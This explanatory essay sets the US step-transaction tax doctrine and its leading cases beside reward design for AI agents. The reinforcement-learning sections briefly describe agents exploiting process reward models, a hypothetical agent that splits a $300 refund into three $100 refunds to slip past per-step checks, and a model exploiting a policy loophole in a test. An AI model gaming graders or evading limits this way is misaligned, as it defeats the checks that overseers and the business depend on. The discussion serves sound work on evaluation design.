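# The step-transaction doctrine and judging an AI agent's actions as one whole

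## How tax law and reinforcement learning score actions step by step

The step-transaction doctrine is a rule of United States tax law that lets a court treat formally separate steps as one transaction for tax purposes. Income tax applies to particular events, such as a sale or a dividend. The law often taxes each event without regard to the events around it, so a taxpayer can sometimes pay less by dividing one deal into several steps. Courts respond by joining the steps, which lawyers also call integrating or collapsing them. Britain and Canada have similar doctrines.

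Reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems through rewards, raises a similar problem. An AI agent works through a task in many steps, and its developers must decide whether to reward each step or only the result. An agent rewarded for each step can learn to split, repeat or pad its steps. An agent rewarded only at the end learns more slowly, and it may be rewarded for a good result that it reached by bad means. In both fields a step is an action counted separately, such as a legal act in a tax plan or an AI agent's reasoning step, turn of conversation or tool call (a command sent to another program).

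### Gain, basis and the form of a deal

If an investor buys shares for $100 and they rise to $150, she is $50 richer, but she generally owes no income tax on the increase until she sells the shares or some other event fixes her profit. Lawyers call such an event a realisation. Under this rule, the authorities do not have to value everyone's property every year, and owners do not face a tax bill before they have the cash to pay it. The rule also makes the tax depend on which events occur and in what order.

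The taxable gain on a sale is the amount received minus the owner's basis. Basis is the owner's cost for tax purposes, usually the purchase price with some later adjustments. The investor who sells at $150 has a basis of $100, so the gain is $50.

Three other events matter for the case below, and the American tax law of 1928 had a different rule for each. A shareholder who received a dividend owed tax on the whole amount if the company had enough accumulated profits, and she could not subtract the cost of her shares. A shareholder who received property because the company was winding up was treated as having sold her shares, so she could subtract her basis, and she paid a lower capital gains rate if she had held the shares for more than two years. In a corporate reorganisation that met the statutory definition, she owed nothing at the time. Part of her old basis passed to her new shares,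 which postponed the tax until she disposed of them.

The form of a deal is the legal acts the parties perform, and its substance is what those acts accomplish. A father who "lends" his daughter money that neither expects her to repay has made a loan in form and a gift in substance. When a court decides that a transaction should be taxed as something other than its form, lawyers call this recharacterisation.

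### The Gregory case

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) is the classic American case on form and substance. Evelyn Gregory owned all the shares of the United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares of the Monitor Securities Corporation. United had bought the Monitor shares in 1922 for $10,413.07, and by 1928 they were worth $133,333.33. Gregory wanted to sell them and keep the money herself.

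The direct route would have triggered two taxes. As Judge Learned Hand (1934) explained in *Helvering v. Gregory*, the appeal court's decision in the same dispute, United would have owed tax on its gain from the sale, and Gregory would have owed a surtax on the dividend that brought her the profit. On the figures above, United's gain would have been about $122,920. United could instead have distributed the Monitor shares to Gregory for her to sell. As the tax scholar Michelle Layser (2023) explains in *Weekly SSRN Tax Article Review and Roundup*, Gregory would still have owed tax on their full value as a dividend, and the law of the time left it unclear whether United would have owed anything. Liquidating United would have given Gregory better tax treatment, but she would also have received all of United's other property, which she did not want.

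Gregory chose a longer route, which took six days. She treated each step separately, and the table shows the tax she reported on each.

| Date (1928) | Step | Tax on the step taken alone |
|---|---|---|
| September 18 | Gregory has the Averill Corporation set up in Delaware | None |
| September 21 | United transfers the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issues all its own shares to Gregory | None for United or Gregory, because the step fits the definition of a reorganisation; $57,325.45 of Gregory's basis passes to her Averill shares |
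| September 24 | Averill dissolves and distributes the Monitor shares to Gregory | None for Averill; Gregory has a gain of $76,007.88 |
| September 24 | Gregory sells the Monitor shares for $133,333.33 | None, because her basis in them now equals their market value |

Gregory calculated the basis figure by moving part of the $350,000 she had paid for her United shares to the Averill shares in proportion to their value, about 16.4 per cent. According to *Helvering v. Gregory* (Polito, 2014), a law review article on Hand's opinion, the plan eliminated the tax on United and reduced Gregory's own taxable amount from $133,333.33 to $76,007.88. Of that smaller sum, 66 per cent qualified for the capital gains rate, because she had held 3,300 of her 5,000 United shares for more than two years.

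The Commissioner of Internal Revenue, the head of the federal tax service, disregarded Averill and taxed Gregory as if United had paid her a dividend of $133,333.33. That added $10,678.16 to her tax bill. She appealed to the Board of Tax Appeals, a specialist tribunal, and won. In *Gregory v. Commissioner*, Steenhagen (1932) wrote for the Board that Averill had been a real corporation for as long as it lasted, and that Congress had written the tax statute in too much detail for officials to ignore a corporation whenever they disliked its purpose. He accepted that such a system could tax a single profit in pieces, and he pointed out that its quirks might favour the government in one case and the taxpayer in the next. His opinion is still a fair statement of the case for taxing step by step, which is that people can read the rules, apply them to each event and know what they owe.

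Hand reversed the Board, though he agreed with much of its reasoning. He held that a transaction did not lose its exemption just because the taxpayer wanted to avoid tax, and that nobody had a duty to choose the arrangement that paid the Treasury most. He also rejected the Commissioner's claim that the steps had no legal effect, because Averill had existed and the shares had changed hands. But he wrote that a sentence can mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes", and that Congress had exempted reorganisations so that people running a business could rearrange it without an immediate tax. The transfer to Averill was not part of the business of either company, so it fell outside the exemption and Gregory owed tax on a dividend.

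The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that result on January 7, 1935. Justice Sutherland affirmed the taxpayer's right to reduce her taxes, or avoid them altogether, by means that the law permits. If Gregory had carried out a genuine reorganisation, her tax motive would have made no difference. The Court had to decide whether what she did, apart from her motive, was what Congress had meant to exempt. Sutherland read the statutory phrase "plan of reorganization" as a plan to reorganise corporate business, but Averill had done no business and was never meant to do any. Gregory had planned its creation and dissolution together, and its only function was to pass shares to her. He called the whole plan a "conveyance masquerading as a corporate reorganization".

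Scholars still dispute the decision. Polito argues that the statute was clear on the question, that its wording reflected a compromise in Congress between competing views of how to tax corporate profits, and that Hand replaced this compromise with his own preference for taxing those profits twice. David Elkins (2024), in *Gregory v. Helvering*, objects that the courts examined the wrong step, according to Layser's summary. He argues that the reorganisation only divided Gregory's company in two, which saved her no tax. The saving came from winding up Averill, which let her subtract her basis and pay the capital gains rate, and nobody at the time considered that sort of liquidation abusive.

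Elkins is right about where the saving appears in the arithmetic. But Gregory could not have liquidated the Monitor shares alone without first separating them from the rest of United, so the saving depended on taking both steps in sequence. Layser has a similar reservation, noting that the transaction was arguably abusive as a whole and that it is unclear how much weight to give any single provision.

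Elkins nonetheless counts the case as the source of the American doctrines against tax avoidance, including the step-transaction doctrine. Courts were later more explicit about joining steps together. In *Helvering v. Alabama Asphaltic Limestone Co.* (1942, text on FindLaw), which concerned an insolvent company, the Supreme Court described the separate steps as "integrated parts of a single scheme". Treating the steps as one brought the deal within the definition of a reorganisation, whereas the deal in *Gregory* had fallen outside it. US courts now use three tests to decide when steps belong together, based on binding commitments, the interdependence of the steps and the intended end result.

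### Agents, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by letting it act and then rewarding what it did. At each step, the agent faces a situation, called the state, and chooses an action, which changes the state. For an agent that answers customers' complaints, the state might be the conversation so far and the customer's records, and an action might be sending a message or issuing a refund. The agent chooses according to a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. If the agent runs on a language model, the model's numerical weights determine the policy.

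The full sequence of observations and actions from the start of a task to its end is a trajectory, or episode, and the number of steps in it is the horizon, H. The return is the total reward that the trajectory earns. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a recent textbook, uses the customary letters: *s* for a state, *a* for an action, *r* for a reward, π for the policy and γ for the discount factor, a number that makes later rewards count for less. In those symbols the return is

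G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H.

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at the tenth step adds only about 0.39 to the return. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. Training runs many episodes and adjusts the policy to make trajectories with high returns more probable. The agent needs no plan or motive for this to happen. If a habit raises the return, training makes it more frequent, whether or not the developers wanted it.

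Developers can reward an agent for each step, which is called a process reward, or once for the result of the whole episode, which is called an outcome reward. An outcome reward might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Process rewards require every step to be assessed, and people cannot read millions of steps, so developers often use a process reward model (PRM). They train this second model on examples of good and bad steps until it can score new ones. Language models have learned to exploit such scores, much as taxpayers exploit tax rules that apply to single events.

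Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a common way to train language models on outcome rewards. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a grader gives each answer one reward. The algorithm then computes a credit for each answer:

credit = (reward of the answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

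If two of eight answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the other six receive 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a correct answer gets a credit of about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. Every token (a word or a piece of a word) in an answer receives that answer's credit. If a correct answer contains a blunder that the model later repaired, each token in the blunder gets the same +1.73 as the tokens in the line that solved the problem. DeepSeek's researchers also described a version of GRPO with process rewards, in which the credit varies within an answer.

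### Each step, the end state, or all the steps together

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a trial from its outcome. The transcript records every output, tool call and intermediate result, while the outcome is the final state of the environment. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, that claim is part of the transcript, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

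The guide gives an example of a test for a customer-service agent. The agent must verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation. At the end, the records must show a resolved complaint and a processed refund. Suppose a customer asks for $300 and the agent issues three refunds of $100 each. A grader that scores each step alone finds every refund within the limit. A grader that makes an end-state judgement checks only the final records, which show a resolved complaint and a processed refund, so it catches the excess only if its designers thought to check the total. A grader that makes a whole-trajectory judgement reads all the steps together, including how the agent obtained the result, and reaches one verdict. On that reading, the agent probably made a single refund of $300 in three pieces. This is uncertain because the verdict depends on what the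 company wanted the limit to do, just as Gregory's tax depended on what Congress wanted the exemption to do.

Judging by purpose can also favour the agent. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy during a flight-booking test. The model failed the test as written, although its solution served the user better.

The same distinction applies to Gregory's case. Scoring each step alone gives the table above and the gain of $76,007.88. An end-state judgement would consider only that Gregory now had the cash and United no longer had the Monitor shares. A plain dividend followed by a sale would have left them in the same position, so this judgement would favour the government, as the Supreme Court did, but for a cruder reason. It would also get other cases wrong. If Averill had been set up to run a real business and had closed after ten years of doing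 so, Gregory might have ended up with the same shares, and on the Court's reasoning the original reorganisation would have kept its exemption. The case was decided on facts about the path, namely that Averill lasted six days, did nothing except pass on the Monitor shares, and was intended from the beginning to be closed. A court that applies the step-transaction doctrine judges the whole trajectory in this sense. It reads the steps together to decide what they amount to, and treats the final position as only part of the evidence.

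Whole-trajectory judgement differs from giving one reward per episode, although both produce a single number. GRPO with an outcome reward gives one number for the whole answer, but the grader may have read only the last line. A developer could instead have a grader read the entire trajectory and use its verdict as the GRPO reward. The agent that split the refund would then lose reward for doing so, but the algorithm would still spread the penalty evenly over everything the agent wrote, including the message in which it correctly verified the customer's identity.

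## The three tests US courts use to join steps

Before a court can judge a series of steps as a whole, it has to decide which steps belong to the series. The answer is rarely obvious, because business dealings often have no clear beginning or end. The three tests that US courts use can also lead to different answers on the same facts.

*Attacking Tax Shelters* (Grossberg, 2018) gives an example of how joining steps can change the tax owed. George owns property with a basis of $10 and a market value of $100. He transfers it to a new company, Newco, in return for all 100 of its shares, and ten days later he sells 40 of them to Isabella for $40. An owner who transfers property to a company owes no tax on the transfer if it leaves him with control, meaning at least 80 per cent of the shares. If a court treats the steps separately, George met that condition and owes tax only on the sale, where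 his gain is $36 (the $40 price minus $4, the part of his basis that belongs to the 40 shares). If a court joins the steps, the transfer left George with only 60 per cent of Newco, so his whole $90 gain is taxable. Treating the steps separately therefore postpones the tax on the other $54.

### Binding commitment

Under the binding-commitment test, a court joins the steps only if the parties were already legally bound to take the later steps when they took the first one. The leading case is *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968), a U.S. Supreme Court decision about a spin-off. In a spin-off, a company separates one of its businesses and passes shares in it to its own shareholders.

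Pacific Telephone and Telegraph provided telephone service in California, Oregon, Washington and Idaho. In 1961 it moved its business in the other three states out of the California company and into a new one, Pacific Northwest Bell. Pacific needed cash, so it gave its shareholders rights to buy the new shares at a discount, for $16 and six rights per share. In September 1961 it issued enough rights to transfer about 57 per cent of the new company, and in June 1963 it offered the remaining 43 per cent. The Gordons, who were minority shareholders, paid $4,096 for 256 shares in October 1961, when the market price averaged $26. They saved about $2,560 and did not report it as income.

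A discount of this kind was normally a taxable dividend. Congress had made an exception for spin-offs, but only if the company distributed all its shares in the new business or, on certain conditions, at least 80 per cent of them. The 1961 offering covered less than 80 per cent, but the two offerings together covered every share. The Gordons therefore wanted the Court to join the two offerings, which the government opposed.

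Justice Harlan sided with the government. He reasoned that income tax is assessed annually, so the character of a transaction cannot stay undecided indefinitely, pending events that may never happen. The steps could fall in different tax years, but Pacific had to be committed to the later ones from the start. It had told its shareholders only that it expected to offer the remaining shares within about three years, as it needed capital, and had promised no amount, date or price. Harlan considered it little more than luck that Pacific had distributed the rest before the dispute reached the courts.

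In the U.S. Tax Court's *Penrod, Robert A., et al. v. Comm* (1987), Judge Simpson credited the binding commitment test with making tax planning more certain, because a judge can apply it by looking for an obligation without asking what anyone intended. This also makes the test easy to avoid. Parties who fully intend to take the last step can keep the steps separate by not promising it, or get them joined by signing a contract for it.

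Simpson's account of an earlier case, *Heintz v. Commissioner* (1955), shows how this can happen. The owners of an arms manufacturer sold it in March 1946 for $5 million in cash and 60,000 preferred shares in the buyer. They wanted to dispose of their whole interest, and they accepted the shares only after the buyer's representatives assured them that a public offering would turn the shares into cash within 30 days. The 35-page contract did not include that assurance. The Tax Court joined the steps anyway, which a strict binding-commitment test would not have allowed. Ray Knight and Lee Knight write in *A walk through the step-transaction doctrine* (The Tax Adviser, 2021) that courts now seldom use that test.

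### Mutual interdependence

Under the interdependence test, a court considers whether the legal relations that one step created would have been fruitless without the rest of the series. In effect, it asks whether the parties would still have had a reason to take the first step if they had stopped there.

An early leading case is the Tax Court's decision in *American Bantam Car Co. v. Commissioner* (1948). Wood (2002) notes in *Revisiting The Step Transaction Doctrine* that the case arose under the rule in George's example, which exempts a transfer of property to a company that the owner controls. According to the Tax Adviser article, the owners already had a plan to dispose of the shares that gave them control, but the court still treated the steps as separate. Under this test, a plan to take a later step is therefore not enough to join the steps, because the earlier one may have its own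 purpose. On that reasoning, George might keep his exemption if he had a business for Newco to run and would have set it up without Isabella, even if he had always planned to sell her some shares.

A federal appeals court reached the opposite result in *Security Industrial Insurance Co. v. United States* (1983), which Grossberg describes. E. J. Ourso controlled the insurer Security and wanted to acquire a rival, Southern. His lender required him to form a holding company. That company bought Southern's shares for cash and then wound Southern up, while Security took over Southern's insurance policies. Security described this as a purchase of shares followed by a separate, tax-free reorganisation.

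A reorganisation must satisfy continuity of interest, which means the owners of the acquired business must keep a substantial stake in the combined one. The exemption is for people who have changed the form of their investment, not for those who have sold it. Taken alone, the second step would have met this condition, since the holding company owned all the companies involved, but Southern's original shareholders had received only cash. The court asked whether each step had "a reasoned economic justification standing alone". The share purchase did not, because the holding company could not have repaid its loan without the later agreements with Security. The court joined the steps and taxed the deal as a purchase of assets.

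The interdependence test is harder to evade than the binding-commitment test, since parties cannot make a pointless step useful by leaving something out of a contract. It is also less objective than it sounds, because a court cannot decide whether a step would have been fruitless without knowing what the parties hoped to gain. An owner who swaps his company for shares in a larger one has achieved his purpose if he wants to stay invested, but very little if he wants cash. For this reason, the U.S. Tax Court called the interdependence test a variation of the end-result test.

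### End result

Under the end-result test, a court joins formally separate steps if the parties intended them from the outset as parts of a single transaction to reach a particular result. The classic case is *King Enterprises, Inc. v. The United States* (U.S. Court of Claims, 1969).

King was one of eleven shareholders in Tenco, a maker of instant coffee. On September 3, 1959, the shareholders agreed to sell Tenco to Minute Maid, a producer of frozen orange juice, for $3 million in cash, $2.55 million in promissory notes and Minute Maid shares worth about $5.77 million. In December Minute Maid's directors approved merging Tenco into Minute Maid, which took effect at the end of April 1960.

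If the sale stood alone, King owed tax on its entire gain from the sale, for which it received about $1.06 million in shares, cash and notes. If the sale and the merger were one transaction, the deal qualified as a reorganisation, because shares made up just over half of the price and gave Tenco's owners a continuing interest. King could then defer tax on its Minute Maid shares. It would report the $520,894 in cash and notes as a dividend, and since a company could deduct 85 per cent of such dividends, only about $78,000 would be taxable.

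The government relied on *Gordon* and pointed out that nobody had been obliged to carry out the merger. The court answered that *Gordon* had concerned a different kind of reorganisation, with its own statutory requirement about how many shares a company must distribute, and ruled for King. The evidence of a plan was thin, and Grossberg reports that no testimony showed Tenco's shareholders had known about the merger when they sold. The court inferred a plan from how soon the merger followed the sale, and concluded that the plan had been "something more than inchoate, if something less than announced".

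The end-result test is the broadest of the three because a court can use it to join steps that the parties never promised to take, including steps that might have been worth taking alone. But the tax then depends on proving what people intended on a past date. The Tax Adviser article points out that courts also cannot apply the test literally, because it would cover every business deal that people carry out in stages for ordinary commercial reasons. Some courts have narrowed it by requiring proof of an understanding between the parties. Where a single shareholder controls the company and could easily change his mind, the Tax Court has demanded compelling evidence of a "firm and fixed plan". These requirements make the test more predictable, but they are hard to reconcile with *King Enterprises*, where the court relied heavily on timing.

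### Two groups of McDonald's owners

Two disputes over McDonald's restaurants allow a nearly controlled comparison of the tests. In each, a group of franchise owners merged their companies into McDonald's Corporation in exchange for its shares. McDonald's wanted to pay in shares so that it could use pooling of interests, an accounting method that accounting rules did not permit for a cash purchase. The shares were unregistered, so the owners could not readily sell them to the public until McDonald's registered them with the securities regulator. Both groups sold most of their shares within eight months.

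Both cases depended on continuity of interest. If the merger stood alone, the owners had exchanged one investment for another, and the deal was a reorganisation. If the merger and the later sale were one transaction, the owners had sold their restaurants for cash. They would then owe tax on their gain at the time of the merger, while McDonald's would have a basis equal to the price it had paid, and so larger depreciation deductions in later years.

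In *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois, Inc. v. C.I.R.* (1982), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a case about a group led by Melvin Garb and Harold Stern. They had built up restaurants in several states, their relations with McDonald's had soured, and they wanted cash. McDonald's proposed that they take shares and sell them promptly through a registration it planned for June 1973. The merger closed on April 1, and the group received 361,235 shares. The group was not obliged to sell, but its contract allowed it to join any registration McDonald's made within six years, and to demand one if McDonald's made none in the first year.

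In June a critical report on McDonald's shares sent the price from $60 to $52, and McDonald's postponed the registration. The group accepted the delay and did not try to withdraw. McDonald's completed the registration on October 3, and the group then sold almost all its shares at more than $71. McDonald's treated the merger as a purchase on its tax return, and the 27 subsidiaries that received the restaurants claimed depreciation on the higher basis. The Commissioner called the merger a reorganisation and demanded another $566,403 in tax, so McDonald's needed the court to join the merger and the sale.

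In *Penrod*, Jack Penrod, his brothers Bob and Chuck, and their brother-in-law Ron Peeples owned restaurants in South Florida. McDonald's president approached Jack in February 1975 about acquiring the restaurants, and Jack never asked for cash. On May 15 the group received 106,464 McDonald's shares. Their lawyer had negotiated a right to demand registration of the shares, as he did for every client in such a deal. The owners could have used this right from mid-August, when the share price was about $44, but they waited until November 11, when it was $58. They sold about 90 per cent of their shares on January 12, 1976, for about $60 each. In this case the Commissioner wanted to join the steps, and the sellers objected.

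| Test | Garb-Stern group (steps joined) | Penrod group (steps kept apart) |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment: did the owners have to sell? | No contract required a sale, but the appeals court thought the facts met the "spirit, if not the letter" of the test | No commitment; the court did not decide whether this alone would keep the steps apart |
| Interdependence: was the merger fruitless without the sale? | Yes; the group would not have agreed to the merger without a guarantee that it could sell the shares | No; the owners took the shares as an investment |
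| End result: did the owners intend from the outset to obtain cash? | Yes; they had sought cash throughout the negotiations | No; they decided to sell after the merger |

The owners' intention at the time of the merger decided the case. Both groups had registration rights, neither had promised to sell, and both sold soon afterwards. But the Garb-Stern group had insisted on cash before the merger and stayed ready to sell when the price fell. The Seventh Circuit treated the right to sell as what the group received for agreeing to merge. As Grossberg observes, the court also stretched the binding-commitment test by accepting an extremely likely sale in place of the legal obligation the test required.

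The finding about the Penrods was less secure. Jack had been planning a rival restaurant chain, Wuv's, since 1974, and he set up its company the day after the merger. The Commissioner argued that Jack had always meant to sell his shares to pay for the chain. But Jack had calculated that he could open 30 restaurants with $1.5 million of his own funds. In October he arranged a loan of up to $2 million for himself and Wuv's, and his representative told the bank that Jack would keep about $2 million worth of McDonald's shares as security. The other three owners had hoped to run their own McDonald's franchises until they fell out with McDonald's. The U.S. Tax Court found that these facts supported the owners' testimony that they had meant to keep their shares.

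Some of the evidence could support either side. The owners' lawyers had recorded that their clients had no present intention to sell, but this was in an opinion that the merger was tax-free, so the clients had every reason to say they had no such intention. The owners' failure to demand registration in August might show that they wanted to keep the shares or only that they were waiting for a better price, and Judge Simpson admitted that he did not know which.

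The Commissioner also changed position between the two cases. Taxpayers who wanted the tax service to confirm in advance that a merger was a reorganisation had to state that the sellers had no plan to dispose of too many of their new shares. In the Garb-Stern dispute, however, the Commissioner argued that the group's firm plan to sell did not matter. Grossberg reports that the Seventh Circuit warned of "heads-I-win, tails-you-lose" law, in which the government could insist on whichever reading brought in more tax.

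According to *Tax-free reorganizations*, an article that cites the Seventh Circuit decision, later regulations effectively overruled both cases on continuity of interest. The cases are still useful for comparing the tests, but owners can no longer rely on them to determine whether they will lose the exemption if they sell after a merger.

### Elapsed time and the choice of test

A short interval between steps makes it easier to argue that they belong together, but time alone does not decide a case. Grossberg cites decisions in which courts joined steps five years apart and treated steps within 30 minutes of each other as separate. The interval was about eight months in both *King Enterprises* (from agreement to merger) and *Penrod* (from merger to sale), yet the courts reached opposite results. Wood observes that courts now give more weight to intention than to timing. A short interval therefore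 serves mainly as evidence of a plan, as it did in *King Enterprises*, and other evidence can outweigh it.

Real financial risk during the interval does not necessarily separate the steps either. The Garb-Stern group held its shares for six months while the price fell by $8 and then recovered to more than $71. The appeals court still joined the merger and the sale because the group had intended to sell throughout.

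According to the Tax Adviser article, courts apply the binding-commitment test only when a substantial period separates the steps. Justice Harlan required a commitment in *Gordon* because the second offering came almost 21 months after the first, in a later tax year, and shareholders had to file returns in the meantime. The Garb-Stern merger and sale, by contrast, both took place in 1973, so the whole series was complete before anyone filed a return for that year.

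Courts have no settled rule for choosing among the tests, and the choice can decide the case. When the Tax Court first heard the Garb-Stern dispute in 1981, it found that the group had a "direct and unwavering intent" to sell, but it kept the steps separate because the group had no obligation to sell. The Seventh Circuit accepted the same facts and reversed, saying that the Tax Court had claimed to apply the interdependence test but had actually required a binding commitment. Everyone acknowledged the plan but nobody had promised to carry it out, so the binding-commitment test would keep the steps separate and the end-result test would join them.

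The U.S. Court of Claims quoted a possible explanation for the disorder: there may be several rules, each suited to a different provision of the tax code. This would reconcile *Gordon*, which concerned the shares a company must distribute in a spin-off, with *King Enterprises*, which concerned the interest that sellers must keep in a merged business. It is less helpful to a taxpayer whose case falls under a provision that no court has considered. Courts often apply more than one test and show that the results agree. Wood finds that judges give a factor great weight in one case and little in the next, and sometimes combine factors or invent new ones.

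### Proposals for reform

Grossberg would replace the three tests with two objective ones. For unrelated parties, a court would ask whether their conduct showed a mutual intention to combine the steps. It would read the documents and other evidence of their obligations as a reasonable person in the other party's position would, and it would ignore any intention that neither side revealed. Courts already use this approach to decide whether two people have made a contract.

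For related parties, such as relatives or companies with the same owner, Grossberg would disregard intention because they can disguise it too easily. A court would instead ask whether unrelated parties facing similar business and economic constraints would have arranged the deal in similar steps. His example is *True v. United States* (1999). A True family oil company bought ranch land and exchanged it with another family company for oil and gas leases. The second company had already deducted the full cost of the leases, but the first carried its basis in the land over to the leases and claimed deductions on them again. The land then passed through the family to its ranching partnership. An appeals court joined the steps after the family admitted it had intended the land for the ranch from the beginning. Under Grossberg's test, the government would not need that admission, because the court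 would ask why an oil company with no ranching business would have bought ranch land.

Courts objected to the binding-commitment test because people who know that judges will study their documents can leave their plans out of them. The same objection applies to the test for unrelated parties. Grossberg's test partly avoids this problem because it also allows evidence from outside the written contract. A court could consider the spoken assurance in *Heintz*, and the Garb-Stern group's demand for cash would be plain to any reasonable person negotiating with it. But the test would probably have changed the result in *King Enterprises*, where nothing showed that the sellers knew what Minute Maid was planning.

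A different objection to the test for related parties is that a court would have to imagine how strangers would behave in a situation that may arise only within a family or a group of companies. Grossberg can reply that courts already make a similar comparison in commercial law to tell a genuine lease from a disguised loan.

A narrower reform would keep the existing tests but limit the end-result test when one company buys another's shares and then merges with it, as Minute Maid did. Grossberg lists *King Enterprises* among the most debated cases on the subject, and Jeffrey Kwall and Kristina Maynard titled their 2004 article on it *Dethroning King Enterprises*. The strongest reason for a limit is that the sellers' tax depends on a merger the buyer controls. Tenco's shareholders gave up their shares in 1959, but Minute Maid completed the merger the next year. King gained from the court's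 decision to join the steps, but a shareholder who had sold at a loss could have lost the deduction, because the law disregards losses as well as gains when owners exchange shares in a reorganisation.

The argument against a limit is that it would let companies choose their tax treatment by choosing the order of their steps. Minute Maid would have ended up with Tenco's business, and Tenco's owners with the same cash, notes and shares, whether the companies merged at once or Minute Maid bought the shares first. In *Penrod*, Judge Simpson acknowledged that a test based on intention makes planning harder, but he credited it with taxing what the parties had really done. Neither argument settles the question, because sellers need to know at the time of sale what tax they owe, but the test is useful precisely when the buyer has not yet committed to the next step.

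Restricting the test would make no difference where the parties agree on both steps in advance. In a 2001 ruling, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) considered a company that acquired another through one merger and immediately carried out a second merger under the same plan. A court could join those steps under the binding-commitment test. Another ruling that year concerned a public offer for 51 per cent of a company's shares, followed by a merger to acquire the rest. The IRS assumed that the two steps formed one transaction, although nothing in the facts made the offer conditional on the merger. Wood reports that this puzzled practitioners, and that some IRS officials said the ruling was not meant to explain when the doctrine applies.

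## What joining the steps changes, and its limits

After a court has joined a series of steps, it still has to decide what they amounted to. The U.S. Tax Court compared the problem to a journey in *Smith v. Commissioner* (1982), in a passage that The Tax Adviser quotes. A taxpayer who wants to get from point A to point D makes unnecessary stops at B and C, solely to change the tax that would be due on the direct path. A court may disregard or rearrange the stops and tax the direct path from A to D.

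In Gregory's case, Averill was the unnecessary stop. Without it, United had simply passed the Monitor shares to its owner as a dividend.

The U.S. Supreme Court endorsed this approach in *Commissioner v. Clark* (1989), a dispute over cash that a shareholder received in a merger. It said that courts may not consider the steps of an integrated transaction separately from the whole, even if the steps are formally distinct. Linking the steps lets a court base the tax "on a realistic view of the entire transaction".

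### A supermarket sold for $300,000

Two years later, Brorby (1991), writing for the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on that statement in *Associated Wholesale Grocers, Inc., et al. v. U.S* to deny a company a tax loss. Through a subsidiary, Associated owned 99.97 per cent of Weston, a holding company for supermarkets. It had paid $11,727,716 for the Weston shares, but Weston's assets were now worth $9,374,458. Associated no longer wanted to run shops through subsidiaries, and Thomas Elder, who managed one of those subsidiaries, Weston Market, wanted to buy it.

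If Associated had simply liquidated Weston, it could not have claimed its loss of $2,353,258. Under section 332 of the tax code, a parent company that owns at least 80 per cent of a subsidiary and liquidates it reports neither a gain nor a loss. The rule is meant to help companies simplify their structures.

The parties instead carried out two steps on December 23, 1980. First, Weston merged into a company that Elder had set up, which paid $300,000 in cash and a promissory note for $9,049,703. Immediately afterward, Associated bought back everything Weston had owned except Weston Market, for the amount of the note plus the cash that Weston's few minority shareholders had received. Associated reported a sale at a loss. It argued that section 332 did not apply because it no longer owned any Weston shares when the assets came back.

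Brorby joined the steps under the interdependence test because the merger agreement would end automatically if the buy-back agreement did. The buy-back agreement also referred to the merger agreement for the list of assets, which were worth over $9 million. He then ignored everything in the first step that the second had undone. Elder's company had given a note and got its value back, and Associated had given up most of the assets and got them back. Taken together, the steps amounted to Elder buying a supermarket for $300,000 and Associated liquidating Weston, so Associated could not claim the loss.

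Associated had designed the deal hoping to claim that loss, but the loss was real, because Weston had cost more than it was now worth. Associated complained that joining the steps would deprive it of the deduction forever. Brorby answered that a harsh result was no reason to tax the deal according to its form. Associated also argued that the first step had a business purpose, buying out the minority shareholders. Brorby doubted that this mattered much, since those shareholders held at most 0.03 per cent of the shares. He had also found no case in which a business purpose prevented a court from joining steps.

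Section 332 applies to gains as well as losses, so the same reasoning would have spared Associated a tax bill if Weston had risen in value. Brorby quoted an earlier decision for the principle that courts should view a unified plan as a whole, whether doing so imposes tax or relieves it. The Tenth Circuit had once upheld relief on that ground.

Associated's best precedent was *Granite Trust Co. v. United States* (1956), in which a company avoided an earlier version of the same rule. Granite expected to lose money liquidating a subsidiary, so it sold 20.5 per cent of the shares to fall below the 80 per cent threshold. It later sold another twenty shares and gave two to charity, to fail a second condition that is no longer in the code. The First Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled only on the later transfers and allowed the loss. It reasoned that the new owners really owned their shares.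 If one of them had gone bankrupt the next day, his creditors could have claimed his shares.

By contrast, twelve days before Elder's company received the assets, it had agreed to return most of them. Both Granite and Associated arranged their steps to claim a loss, but Granite permanently gave up its shares.

### Two acquisitions with the same outcome

The form of the steps still matters after they are joined. The Tax Adviser's *Characterizing multistep transactions* (2020) compares two revenue rulings, which are published statements of how the IRS applies the law to a set of facts. In both rulings, a parent company sets up a temporary subsidiary, which merges into a target company. The target survives, and its shareholders receive shares in the parent and some cash. The parent then takes over all the target's assets, through a second merger in Revenue Ruling 2001-46 and by liquidating the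 target in Revenue Ruling 2008-25.

Suppose a shareholder has a basis of $10 in her target shares and receives $100 for them, split between shares and cash as in each ruling. If the deal is a reorganisation, she owes tax now only on the part of her gain that she received in cash. If it is a purchase, she owes tax on the whole $90 gain.

The first merger, taken alone, qualifies as a reorganisation only if the target's shareholders exchange at least 80 per cent of the target for voting shares in the parent. A direct merger of the target into the parent requires only continuity of interest, which a smaller proportion of shares can satisfy, as in *King Enterprises*.

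| | Revenue Ruling 2001-46 (first situation) | Revenue Ruling 2008-25 |
|---|---|---|
| What the shareholder receives | $70 in parent shares and $30 in cash | $90 in parent shares and $10 in cash |
| How the parent takes over the target's assets | Merger | Liquidation |
| Gain taxed now if the first merger stands alone | $90 | $10 |
| Gain taxed now under the ruling | $30 | $90 |

In the 2001 ruling, joining the steps helps the shareholder. The IRS treated the two mergers as a single merger of the target into the parent. That single merger qualified as a reorganisation, so she can defer tax on $60 of her gain.

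Joining the steps hurt the taxpayer in the 2008 ruling. The IRS decided that it had to assess the merger together with the liquidation. Together they were not a reorganisation, so the merger lost the exemption it would have had by itself. But the IRS refused to treat the two steps as a direct merger into the parent, because the target had liquidated instead of merging under state law. It taxed them separately, as a purchase of shares followed by a tax-free liquidation.

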